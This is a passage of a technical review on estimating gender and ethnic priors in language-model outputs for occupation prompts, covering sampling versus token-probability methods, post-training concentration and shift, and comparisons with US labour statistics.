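*r* is the probability that the recorded pronoun would be "she" given all the text before it, so averaging *r* over many texts estimates the same quantity as counting the first pronouns. The probabilities have to be computed under the decoding settings used to sample the texts. Otherwise, the pronoun and the text before it would come from different distributions.

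The hybrid has a lower variance because it removes the luck of the last draw. For a female share of *p*, the variance of one counted pronoun has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r

The first part is the randomness of the pronoun once the preceding text is fixed. The second is the variation between texts, and only this part remains in the hybrid. Suppose *r* is 0.9 in half the texts and 0.7 in the other half. The share is 0.8, the variance of a counted pronoun is 0.16, and the variance of *r* is 0.01. Averaging *r* over 100 texts then gives the same precision as counting pronouns in 1,600 texts.

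The gain is even larger for rare groups. Estimating a share of 0.5% to within a fifth of its value takes roughly 19,000 counted completions. If the rare pronoun's probability is 0.2% in half the texts and 0.8% in the other half, the hybrid needs about 35. The hybrid gains almost nothing when the text already makes one pronoun nearly certain. After "The nurse said that, as a mother of two,", *r* is close to 1, so drawing the pronoun adds almost no randomness for averaging to remove. The method also doesn't reduce the error from using too few templates.

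The closest published procedure is from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, a paper on reducing bias in GPT-2. They started with "the" and an occupation, and let the model continue by top-k sampling. They stopped when "he" and "she" both had a probability above a threshold, and started again if this hadn't happened within 15 words. They kept gendered words out of the text, compared the two pronouns' probabilities at the stopping point, and averaged over many such texts.

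The stopping rule makes sense for its original purpose, which was to produce neutral templates. If it were used to estimate a demographic prior, the estimate would lean towards balance. For instance, if "she" and "he" must each have a probability of at least 5%, a position where "she" has 60% and "he" has 2% doesn't qualify, so the program keeps writing until it reaches a place where "he" is more likely. Stopping when the program samples a pronoun avoids this.

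Averaging over texts matters because the probabilities at one position can be extreme even when the overall output is varied. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, sampled at temperature 1, for lists of hundreds of numbers that followed a stated distribution. In one task, the number 4 was to make up 20% of the list and each of the other eight digits 10%. Averaged over all steps, the token probabilities differed from the counted shares by a mean of at most about 0.04 per number.

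At individual steps, however, four of the models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, usually put more than 90% of the probability on a single number, and that number changed from step to step. Someone who read the probabilities at only one of those steps would have concluded that the model nearly always writes the same number. Mistral Small and GPT-4o spread their probabilities more evenly. Each item in these lists depends on the items before it, just as a pronoun depends on the text before it.

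### First tokens and answers in chat models

The early tests used base models. In a chat model's reply, the first token is often part of a preamble and can reveal little about the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with less likely tokens left its accuracy about the same. The base model's first-token probabilities were much more spread out, and forcing an unlikely start lowered its accuracy from 70% to 55%.

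In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues put 414 multiple-choice opinion survey questions to six chat models. For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability with the answer in the text the model wrote. With the least restrictive instruction, the two differed in 66% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the mismatches were refusals, which can easily be missed when only the letters are ranked. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half the questions.

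The first token also depended more on the prompt than the written answer did. One prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C" as a format example. With that prompt, the large Llama 2 favoured "C" as the first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to begin with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also less sensitive than first tokens to other changes in the prompt.

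These results are consistent with the probabilities being correct. If a model starts with "Sure" 95% of the time, the relative probability of "A" and "C" correctly describes the 5% of replies that give a letter immediately, but it is a poor guide to the replies that begin with "Sure".

The problem persists in larger and newer models. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, produced 32 million simulated survey answers with ten open models and eight ways of extracting an answer. They changed the order and labelling of the options and checked how often a model's answer stayed the same. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the prefix "My answer is" before reading the probabilities raised it only to 0.32. Agreement was 0.76 when the model wrote freely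 and then classified its own text, and 0.74 when the program allowed only valid options in a fixed format.

Probabilities are also harder to measure in models that reason before they answer. Ahnert and colleagues measure them at the first token after the reasoning, which is the only sensible place. But the reasoning is itself sampled at random, so the probabilities depend on which reasoning the model produced. Each measurement gives a single value of *r*, and a researcher needs many of them, as in the hybrid method.

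It is less clear which measurement should count as the model's distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used total variation distance to compare models' answers with the survey answers of demographic groups. GPT-4's distance was 0.550 when measured from its next-token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Equal probabilities for all options would have scored 0.363, which is closer to the survey answers than GPT-4's token probabilities were.

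Meister's team and Ahnert's team both judged methods partly by how well they matched people, which is the right standard for simulating a survey. A demographic prior describes the model's output, whether or not that output resembles people's opinions. If GPT-4 answers a question with one letter at a temperature of 1, its next-token probabilities determine how likely the user is to see each answer. The percentages it states are closer to the survey results but would mislead someone trying to predict its answers.

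For occupation prompts, the method depends on the form of the prompt. If the prompt asks for a story about a nurse, the first token is likely to be a word like "The", which doesn't indicate gender, so the researcher needs a count or the hybrid. If the prompt asks a question with a one-word answer, reading the probabilities works as long as "male", "female" and any other listed answers together account for nearly all the probability. Otherwise, the rest belongs to preambles, refusals and unexpected answers, and the researcher has to sample to find out which.

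### What commercial models reveal

Anyone can run an open model and obtain every probability. Companies that sell access through an API, which lets other programs use the model, disclose much less. As of 2025, according to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Gu and colleagues received probabilities for only five tokens from the models they used through an API, including GPT-4o. Meister and colleagues report next-token results for the GPT and Llama models they tested but none for Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, presumably because Anthropic's API did not provide the probabilities.

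A short list of the most likely tokens is often enough for pronouns. Suppose "she" has 40%, "he" is missing, and the last token on the list has 0.2%. "He" can't be more likely than that, so the odds of "she" over "he" are at least 200 to 1. Gu and colleagues set missing tokens to zero, which has little effect on a share when the listed tokens add up to nearly 1, as they did in their tests. But a log ratio has no finite value when one of the probabilities is zero, so it's better to report the bound. Names are harder, since a model may spread its probability over hundreds of them and most would be missing from the list.

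Requests that set the temperature, top-p or top-k can fail on some newer commercial models. If such a model also doesn't return its probabilities, researchers can't obtain either the untouched distribution or the hybrid. A count is still an unbiased estimate of what the service writes, but the company could change its settings later, so the result needs a date and the exact model version.

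## How chat training changes the sampled results

Post-training can change a sampled demographic prior in two ways. It can concentrate the output, so that the gender the base model already favoured comes up almost every time, or it can shift the output from one gender towards the other. If nurses are women in 80% of a base model's stories and 93% of the chat model's, either effect could be the cause. Comparing several occupations helps, because concentration moves the share of women further from 50%, up in some occupations and down in others, while a shift moves it in the same direction in all of them.

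On the scale of log odds, concentration multiplies and a shift adds. For a female share of *p* in the base model and *p′* in the chat model,

log [ p′ / (1 − p′) ] = a × log [ p / (1 − p) ] + b

An *a* above 1 means concentration, and a positive *b* means a shift towards women. The next table uses invented values, with *a* = 2 for concentration and tripled odds for the shift.

| Female share in the base model | Concentration only | Shift only | Both |
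|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 94% | 92% | 98% |

Concentration lowers the share for the occupation that starts at 20%, while the shift raises it, so this occupation distinguishes the two effects far better than the one that starts at 80%.

### Concentration on one answer

The clearest evidence of concentration comes from tasks in which the prompt specifies the distribution to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. In 200 separate requests at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. In both cases, the model gave only the answer with the higher requested probability instead of giving both answers in roughly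 the requested proportions.

To find out where this comes from, the researchers tested OLMo 2, an open model family whose developer released a version after each stage of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

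One experiment drew 200 answers for each of five target distributions, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would score about 0.04 by chance. A model that always gave each target's most likely answer would score 0.54, the same as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open chat model, scored in the experiment.

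The base models received a different prompt, with three worked examples, because they don't reliably follow plain instructions. Jang and colleagues checked whether the prompt mattered by using the base-style prompt throughout and changing only the model's parameters. They added varying fractions of the difference between the tuned and base parameters to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. About three quarters of the original gap between the two models remained with the same prompt. For OLMo 2, the test covered only the SFT stage and gave almost the same result as before (0.317).

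Additional training alone does not seem to cause the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the base model's training on trillions of further tokens without instruction tuning, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model. Each OLMo 2 stage builds on the previous one, so the figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. The effect has exceptions. On a 70/30 target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a distance of only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

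### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

Raising the temperature flattens a distribution, so it may seem an easy fix. For the 70/30 target, however, GPT-4o's scores for A and B differed by more than 14. Jang and colleagues express this gap in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At a temperature of *T*, a gap of *g* nats gives odds of

P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T)

With a gap *g* of 14 and a temperature *T* of 1, the odds are about 1.2 million to 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's API allows, they are still about 1,100 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 require *g/T* to equal log(7/3), or 0.847, so *T* would have to be 14 / 0.847, or about 16.5.

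Even if the API allowed that, the temperature would apply to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 1, they almost never appear. At 16.5, each has 16% of A's weight, and there are so many of them that A or B comes up only about once in 11,000 draws.

Temperature also can't change which answer is more likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A higher temperature would bring that figure closer to 50% but never below it. The researchers also used their knowledge of 100 target distributions to choose the best temperature for each. This removed only 19% of the typical error beyond what a perfect sampler would make by chance.

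### Random numbers in other models

Other models also concentrate their answers, but to very different degrees. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, and its answers covered 59 of the 100 numbers. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its most common answer became 37, which it gave in 52% of calls.

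*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models directly from their next-token probabilities. When prompted for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66% and another 31%. For OLMo 3, the highest probability was 14% in the base version tested and 69% in the post-trained version. The order of the options also affected the answers. When the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the answers favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, they favoured "left" and "right". Order could similarly affect the answers to a prompt that lists genders as options.

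Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate requests each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. With so many draws, even a coin that is off by 4 percentage points would fail the test, but many of the errors were much larger. On a coin with a 70% chance of one outcome, seven models were off by about 30 points, roughly the error of a model that always gives the more likely outcome.

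One of their tasks comes closer to a demographic prior. They asked six models to write prompts for an image generator, each describing a person in a coat, and specified that 49.5% of the people should be male. The actual share ranged from 2.8% for Llama 4 Scout to 75.0% for GPT-4o, with DeepSeek-V3.2 closest to the target at 60.4%. GPT-4o also described no Hispanic people, when the target was 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian, when the target was 6.5%. Some models described mostly men and others mostly women, but only Llama 4 Scout gave nearly everyone the same gender.

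### Rewards for single answers and for whole distributions

Training that scores one answer at a time gives a model no reason to vary its answers. If one answer earns the highest reward, the average reward is greatest when the model always gives it. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With π₀(x) for the starting model's probability of a text *x*, r(x) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

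π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^( r(x)/β )

For two stories that differ only in the nurse's gender, training changes the log odds by the difference in reward divided by β. If stories about women get slightly higher rewards, the log odds shift by *b* in the earlier formula. If typical-sounding text gets higher rewards, so that the reward rises with the logarithm of π₀(x), training multiplies the log odds, which is concentration. Both effects can occur even if nobody designed the rewards with gender in mind.

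Rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Jang and colleagues found that post-training raised Mistral-7B-v0.3's average distance from 0.20 to 0.45, and the model's developer describes that training as fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training can also push in the other direction. Arabi and colleagues had a model draw 64 answers to the same prompt and scored each draw by whether its answer was too common or too rare:

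score = 2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other draws with that answer)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model draws 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A scores 2 × (0.70 − 59/63), or −0.47, and each B scores 2 × (0.30 − 3/63), or +0.50, so training makes B more likely. The method works only if the draws already vary. If all 64 draws are A, each scores −0.6, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average, which reduces every score to zero, so the model learns nothing.

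With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. On five types of distribution not seen in training, the typical error beyond chance fell by 36%. The researchers also trained the model on opinion questions and draws from an urn, then tested it on versions that gave only clues to the distribution, such as the respondent's country or the balls in the urn. On those versions, the error fell by 56% to 69%.

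To apply the method to occupations, someone would have to choose a target, such as equal shares or labour statistics. A prior sampled from the trained model would then partly measure how well the training had worked.

### How far this applies to occupation prompts

In all the experiments on stated targets, the prompt specifies a distribution or gives the model a basis for working one out. An occupation prompt does neither, so a model that makes every nurse a woman has not failed to follow an instruction, and the results of those experiments apply to demographic priors only by analogy. The answers also differ in form, because a coin flip is a single word, while a story can reveal gender at many points.

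Two further tests by Jang and colleagues come closer because they don't state a target. In one, GPT-4o answered opinion questions as people described by sex, race, age and other traits. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. In the other, four chat models answered open questions, including one about their occupation. The jobs Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave were as varied as about two equally likely answers, while those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as varied as about 46.

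Much of Qwen's concentration depended on the prompt's exact wording. When the researchers drew one of ten paraphrases for each call, the equivalent number of jobs rose from two to nearly seven. An estimate from a single template can therefore make a chat model look more concentrated than it is across many prompts. This test did not include base models, so it can't show how much of the concentration came from post-training.

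In the OLMo 3 narratives that Gadhia and colleagues collected from occupation prompts without a stated gender, post-training made the next token less predictable on average, and stories about the same kind of worker differed more in wording and content. This rules out a general collapse into one story, but the workers could still be mostly one gender. A model could write 20 very different stories about a nurse and make the nurse a woman in all of them. Studies of occupational personas test for this by counting the personas in each demographic group.

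### A shift towards women in OLMo 3

The same OLMo 3 study has the most detailed evidence of a shift. It used a logistic regression on its 15 occupations to estimate how much each checkpoint after the base model (SFT, DPO and RLVR) changed the odds of a female character, holding occupation, education and temperature constant.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a female character relative to the base model | 95% interval |
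|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a female share of 20% to 44%, and a share of 2% to 6%. Differences between jobs remained after post-training. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The estimates increase at each step, but the intervals for the three stages overlap so much that the rise after SFT is uncertain.

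The regression has one term for each stage, which applies equally to every occupation, so it estimates *b* and assumes that *a* is 1. If the base model already portrays most workers in many of the jobs as women, concentration alone could raise the average odds of a woman and look like a shift.

The effect of temperature suggests that SFT could have raised the odds of a female character by sharpening the output. In the regression, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplies the estimated odds of a female character by about 2.6, roughly as much as SFT did. A lower temperature only sharpens the output, so sharpening seems to produce more women for these 15 jobs. Allowing the effect of each training stage to differ between occupations would help separate sharpening from a shift toward female characters.

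### The different prompt for the base model

The largest increase in the odds also coincides with a change of prompt, from a first-person description for the base model to an instruction for the chat checkpoints. Both prompts included a request for missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, so neither measured what the model writes when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

The three chat checkpoints shared one prompt, so differences in wording cannot explain the differences among them. From SFT to RLVR, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14 / 2.31). On the log scale, 73% of the total increase occurred between the base model and SFT, when both the wording and the training changed. Small changes in wording can shift a pronoun distribution substantially, so the prompt could account for some or even most of that increase. Giving the base-style prompt to all four checkpoints, as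 Jang and colleagues did in their fixed-wording test, would largely separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

Gadhia and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million request-response pairs. The data contains 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male words. If the model simply reproduced this ratio, the 7.7% surplus of female words would be far too small to explain a doubling of the odds. Most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male, which would suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

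Neither count rules out the data as the cause. The researchers judged each occupation's gender from the user's request, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. The word count also covers the whole dataset, and a few stories about female workers could affect this task more than many unrelated texts. A more direct test would count the workers' genders in responses that tell a story. The study didn't examine the data for DPO and RLVR.

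### From training text to output

For the original OLMo, the comparison can start one step earlier, with the base model's training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched that text, a three-trillion-token collection called Dolma, for 220 occupations. They retrieved up to 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

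The base model and two tuned versions generated over 3 million texts, using 23 prompts per occupation and four decoding settings. The base model's female shares correlated strongly with those in Dolma but were slightly lower on average, so it amplified the imbalance a little. The tuned versions wrote about women more often, but the usual differences between male and female jobs remained. OLMo 3 shows the same broad pattern. Decoding settings made little difference to the base model but affected the tuned versions.

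The two OLMo studies agree, but prompt wording may still have influenced their results, because Thaler and colleagues also gave the base model unfinished statements and the tuned models questions. Their comparison between Dolma and the base model avoids this problem, but some of the gendered words describe a patient or a colleague instead of the worker. The correlation is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems, since almost any large collection of English text would link nurses with women and carpenters with men. To show that Dolma's proportions cause the output, researchers would have to change them and retrain the model.

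### Asking the model to state the distribution

Asking a chat model for the percentages directly is faster than sampling hundreds of completions, and chat models can be good at it. When the prompt gave GPT-4o a target, the probabilities it wrote differed from the target by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.52 for its sampled answers. However, this result shows little more than an ability to repeat numbers from the prompt.

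A test on US opinion surveys is more informative because the prompt did not contain the results. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions as 100 different people and, separately, state how the public had answered them. The distance from the real results was 0.46 for the individual answers and 0.22 for the stated distributions. Across the 100 questions, the error in the individual answers was practically uncorrelated with the error in the stated distributions (0.008).

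For the same reason, a stated distribution is a poor substitute for a sampled prior. If a researcher asks what share of nurses are women, a model can answer from labour statistics in its training text. In a hypothetical case, it gives a figure of 87% but makes the nurse a woman in 99% of its stories. The 87% may be an accurate answer about the workforce, but only the 99% describes what the model writes by default. A researcher who relied on the stated figure would conclude that the model matched the workforce and miss that its stories contained almost no male nurses.

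The question "What share of the nurses in your stories are women?" is about the right quantity, but the model would have to predict its own output to answer it. Its ability to recall a statistic is no evidence that it can do this. The prediction would need to be checked against samples, so asking the question would save little time.

The distribution a model states can also be inaccurate. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues studied usually identified the type of distribution and its parameters correctly, but the probabilities it wrote for individual outcomes had a median distance of 0.71 from the target.

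Asking a model for a list of draws is closer to asking it to state a distribution than to sampling from it. GPT-4o's lists of 20 answers matched the stated targets well, but separate lists for the same target were in nearly the same order. For a fair coin, the answers mostly alternated between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one answer, the answers were concentrated again.

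### Iterated learning

Iterated learning is a way to estimate a prior through a chain of questions in which each answer helps generate the next prompt. Psychologists developed it for people, and Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4. To estimate its prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a random man's age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 78, a program drew a new age between 1 and 78 for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity and used the final answers as the estimated prior.

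The method relies on a result about Bayesian reasoners. Let *h* be an answer, such as a lifespan, and *d* the data in a prompt, such as a current age. At each step, the reasoner draws an answer from p(h | d), and the program then draws new data from p(d | h). If the answers already follow the prior p(h), the data follow p(d), and the next answer *h′* has the distribution

Σ (over d) p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′)

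If the values at one step follow the prior, the values at the next step therefore do too. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts from any other distribution converges to the prior, so the starting value eventually stops mattering.

For everyday quantities such as lifespans and film lengths, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people, though its priors often varied less. Zhu and Griffiths also used an estimated prior to predict GPT-4's judgements about causes. The correlation between predicted and actual judgements was 0.86 in one setting and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a prior that treated all values as equally likely. The improvement was small, and the estimated prior had slightly higher error in one setting.

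Each prompt in the chain could report the genders of ten nurses and ask for the share of women among all nurses. The chain would then estimate a prior over possible shares. For a perfect Bayesian reasoner, the mean of that prior equals the probability that the next nurse is a woman, but the genders in a language model's stories may not match the proportions it estimates.

Another version would ask for the gender of one nurse, given an uncertain clue. This targets the right quantity but fails if the model always gives the likelier answer. Suppose the clue is correct 80% of the time and the model's prior is 70% female. After a clue for "male", Bayes' rule gives a 37% chance that the nurse is a woman. If the model samples from these probabilities, the chain settles at 70% women, which matches the prior. If it always gives the likelier answer, it follows the clue every time and the chain settles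 at 50%. With a prior of 90%, a woman is still more likely after a clue for "male", so that model always answers "female" and the chain settles at 100%.

Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that the model answers like a Bayesian. Concentration is one reason to doubt this, and the effect of seeing an earlier answer is another. Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits and included its previous digit in each prompt. The previous digit should have had no bearing on the next, but successive answers were strongly correlated, in a pattern that reversed direction at every step. An occupation chain could similarly swing between "male" and "female" for reasons unrelated to the model's prior for nurses.

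## Comparing the estimates with labour statistics

An estimated female share of 94% for nurses is hard to interpret without a comparison figure. Most studies use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which surveys households and publishes the shares of women and of four ethnic groups among workers in each occupation. According to its *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*, women made up 47.1% of people with jobs in 2024 (76.0 million of 161.3 million).

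The comparison tests whether the people in a model's output have the same demographic mix as the people who do the job. A model can correctly rank occupations by their share of women but get the shares wrong. If it makes every nurse and lawyer a woman and every carpenter a man, it still correctly ranks carpenters below the other two. A study therefore needs to measure both the ranking, using a statistic such as a correlation, and the size of the errors, for example in percentage points.

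### Two baselines, neither of them neutral

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases* distinguishes "ideal" references, which are standards people choose, such as equal treatment of all groups, from "empirical" references, which come from real-world data. Labour statistics are empirical references, and the paper treats them as a description rather than a goal.

Workforce shares reflect past schooling, hiring and discrimination, and decisions about what counts as a job. Kirk and colleagues point out that official figures leave out much of the domestic and informal work that women do. A model that matched the statistics would reproduce these effects and omissions. A target that gives every group an equal share avoids that problem, but it doesn't match the actual workforce, and it depends on which groups are listed. With four ethnic groups, each gets 25%, which would make Asian Americans nearly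 four times as common as they were among US workers in 2019. Adding a fifth group would lower every target to 20%.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged biased. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) reports two scores for each of ten older fill-in-the-blank models. The first is the percentage of occupations that the model splits roughly equally, with 45% to 55% for each gender. The second is the percentage that it puts in the same class as the official figures do (mostly female, mostly male or balanced). On US occupations, the large version of BERT scored 12% on the first and 49% on the second.

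A high second score can also be misleading. The large version of RoBERTa matched 43% of the US occupations, and every occupation it matched was mostly female. A model that predicted "female" for every occupation would produce the same pattern, so the 43% is little evidence that RoBERTa's output follows the workforce.

Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked five OpenAI models for the gender of a worker in a one-word answer, and found all five closer to BLS shares than to a 50% benchmark. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a model's shares P and a reference Q is

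D = Σ P(gender) × log [ P(gender) / Q(gender) ]

Suppose a job is 87% female and the model always answers "female". Its divergence is log(1/0.87), or 0.14, from the workforce and log(1/0.5), or 0.69, from equal shares. A model that always names the majority gender will look closer to the workforce than to equal shares, even though it never produces a man in that job. Bas's result shows that the models usually pick the correct majority, which is weaker than showing that they match the workforce shares.

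Bas also found that the models were closer to the statistics than to people's perceptions of the jobs, but *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite. The studies are hard to reconcile because their tasks differ. In the 2023 study, models chose which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Bas's perception ratings date from 2003 and cover a different set of occupations from the statistics.

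### Matching jobs, groups and countries

An everyday job title in a prompt can match more than one of the several hundred official BLS categories. For "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, used a weighted average of 46% women, combining janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) with maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). A text model that made 60% of its cleaners women would be 31 points above the figure for janitors and building cleaners but 29 points below the figure for maids and housekeeping cleaners. The image generators showed women in only 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners, which is below the figure for either category.

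Kirk and colleagues found official equivalents for 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent job titles. They dropped "clerk", which fitted 25 jobs, and combined four categories for "teacher". Gadhia and colleagues compared "scientist" with the entire group of life, physical and social science occupations. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that BLS published no female share for models, florists or cheerleaders in 2025.

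Other details in the prompts, such as how many describe graduates, can also affect the gap between the narratives and the statistics. Half of Gadhia and colleagues' profiles describe a university graduate, and a degree roughly doubled the odds of a female character. So if women made up 50% of an occupation's non-graduate characters, they would make up about 67% of its graduate characters. BLS shares cover all workers in an occupation, and presumably far fewer than half of carpenters have a degree.

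Ethnic categories bring a different problem, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts Hispanic origin separately from race, so the same worker can appear in both counts. In the BLS table *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2019, workers were 77.7% White, 12.3% Black, 6.5% Asian and 17.6% Hispanic, which adds up to 114%. *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (BLS, 2012) gives the overlap for 2011, when 93% of Hispanic people in the data were White, 3% were Black and 1% were Asian.

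Suppose a model reproduced the 2019 workforce exactly but gave each person a single label, using "Hispanic" for everyone of Hispanic origin. If the 2011 proportions still held, 16.4% of workers (93% of 17.6%) would move from "White" to "Hispanic". The White share would fall to 61.3%, and a simple comparison would wrongly report a shortfall of 16 points. To avoid this, researchers can ask for race and Hispanic origin in separate fields, as BLS does.

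Most comparisons also assume that the worker is American, but an English prompt that names no country gives a model no reason to follow US shares. Touileb and colleagues used official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same BERT model matched 49% of the US occupations but 40% of the British ones. The lists of occupations differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a model that matches one country's data may not match another's as well. *FinGPT* (2023) compares a Finnish model with data from Statistics Finland. When prompted for the name of a person in each occupation, the model produced names whose genders broadly followed the Finnish workforce.

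### From jobs per group to groups per job

Labour statistics give the share of nurses who are women. A study that prompts with "The woman works as a" measures something else, the share of women who are nurses. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(group | job) = P(job | group) × P(group) / Σ (over groups h) P(job | h) × P(h)

P(group) is the group's share of the whole workforce. Researchers can't estimate it from the completions, because they decide how many to draw for each group, so they have to take it from another source. The answer depends on the value they use. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a model gives the job of nurse to 11% of women and 1% of men, and the job of reporter to 2% of each.

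| Assumed female share of the workforce | Female share of nurses | Female share of reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 50% |
| 47% | 91% | 47% |
| 20% | 73% | 20% |

For gender in the United States, setting women's share of the workforce at 47% instead of 50% changes the result by at most 3 points. For ethnicity, the choice of workforce shares can affect the result more than the model does. Kirk and colleagues report how often GPT-2 gave "security guard" as the occupation for men of four ethnic groups, and the last column uses 2019 workforce shares as weights.

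| Men | Share who are guards | Share of guards if groups are equal in size | Share of guards with US workforce weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6% | 20% | 61% |
| Black | 8% | 27% | 13% |
| Asian | 7% | 23% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 30% | 21% |

The same completions make White men either the smallest group of guards or a clear majority. (The last column treats the overlapping BLS categories as separate groups and rescales them to 100%.)

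Because the weights come from the real workforce, some agreement with real occupations is built in. If GPT-2's completions had not varied with ethnicity, the conversion would have given every job the ethnic mix of the whole workforce, which is roughly right for many jobs. Kirk and colleagues found low squared errors for ethnicity, especially for Asian and Black workers. But both groups are small, so even this baseline would have small errors in percentage points. A fairer test would measure how much closer GPT-2's estimates are to the real figures than the baseline's.

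### GPT-2 and the US workforce

The 2021 study by Kirk and colleagues is old, but few later ones are as large. They drew 396,000 completions from the smallest GPT-2 model, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 196,000 came from 28 identity templates such as "The Hispanic woman works as a", with 7,000 completions each. The other 200,000 came from 200 first names, with 1,000 each.

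The researchers compared the female share of each matched job with the 2019 statistics using Kendall's tau. This rank correlation is the share of occupation pairs that the two sources put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result for women was 0.628, so the job with the higher female share was the same in GPT-2's output and the statistics for about 81% of pairs, ignoring ties.

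GPT-2's gender skews were also milder than the real ones. Its female share was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women were under 25% of workers, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they were over 75%.

The figure for female-dominated jobs may be partly an artefact. To adjust for the workforce, the paper multiplies each job's female share by 0.94 (47/50) and its male share by 1.06. Bayes' rule then requires dividing each result by their sum, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. Without the division, a job that GPT-2 gave only to women would appear as 94% female, which could account for most of the 6.5 points. In male-dominated jobs, leaving it out would change the female share by less than a point.

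GPT-2 was much less accurate about the range of jobs women hold. Eight jobs made up half of its outputs for women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs covered 41% of its outputs for women and 17% of employed American women. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. "Waitress" made up 14% of the outputs for women, probably partly because the word itself is gendered.

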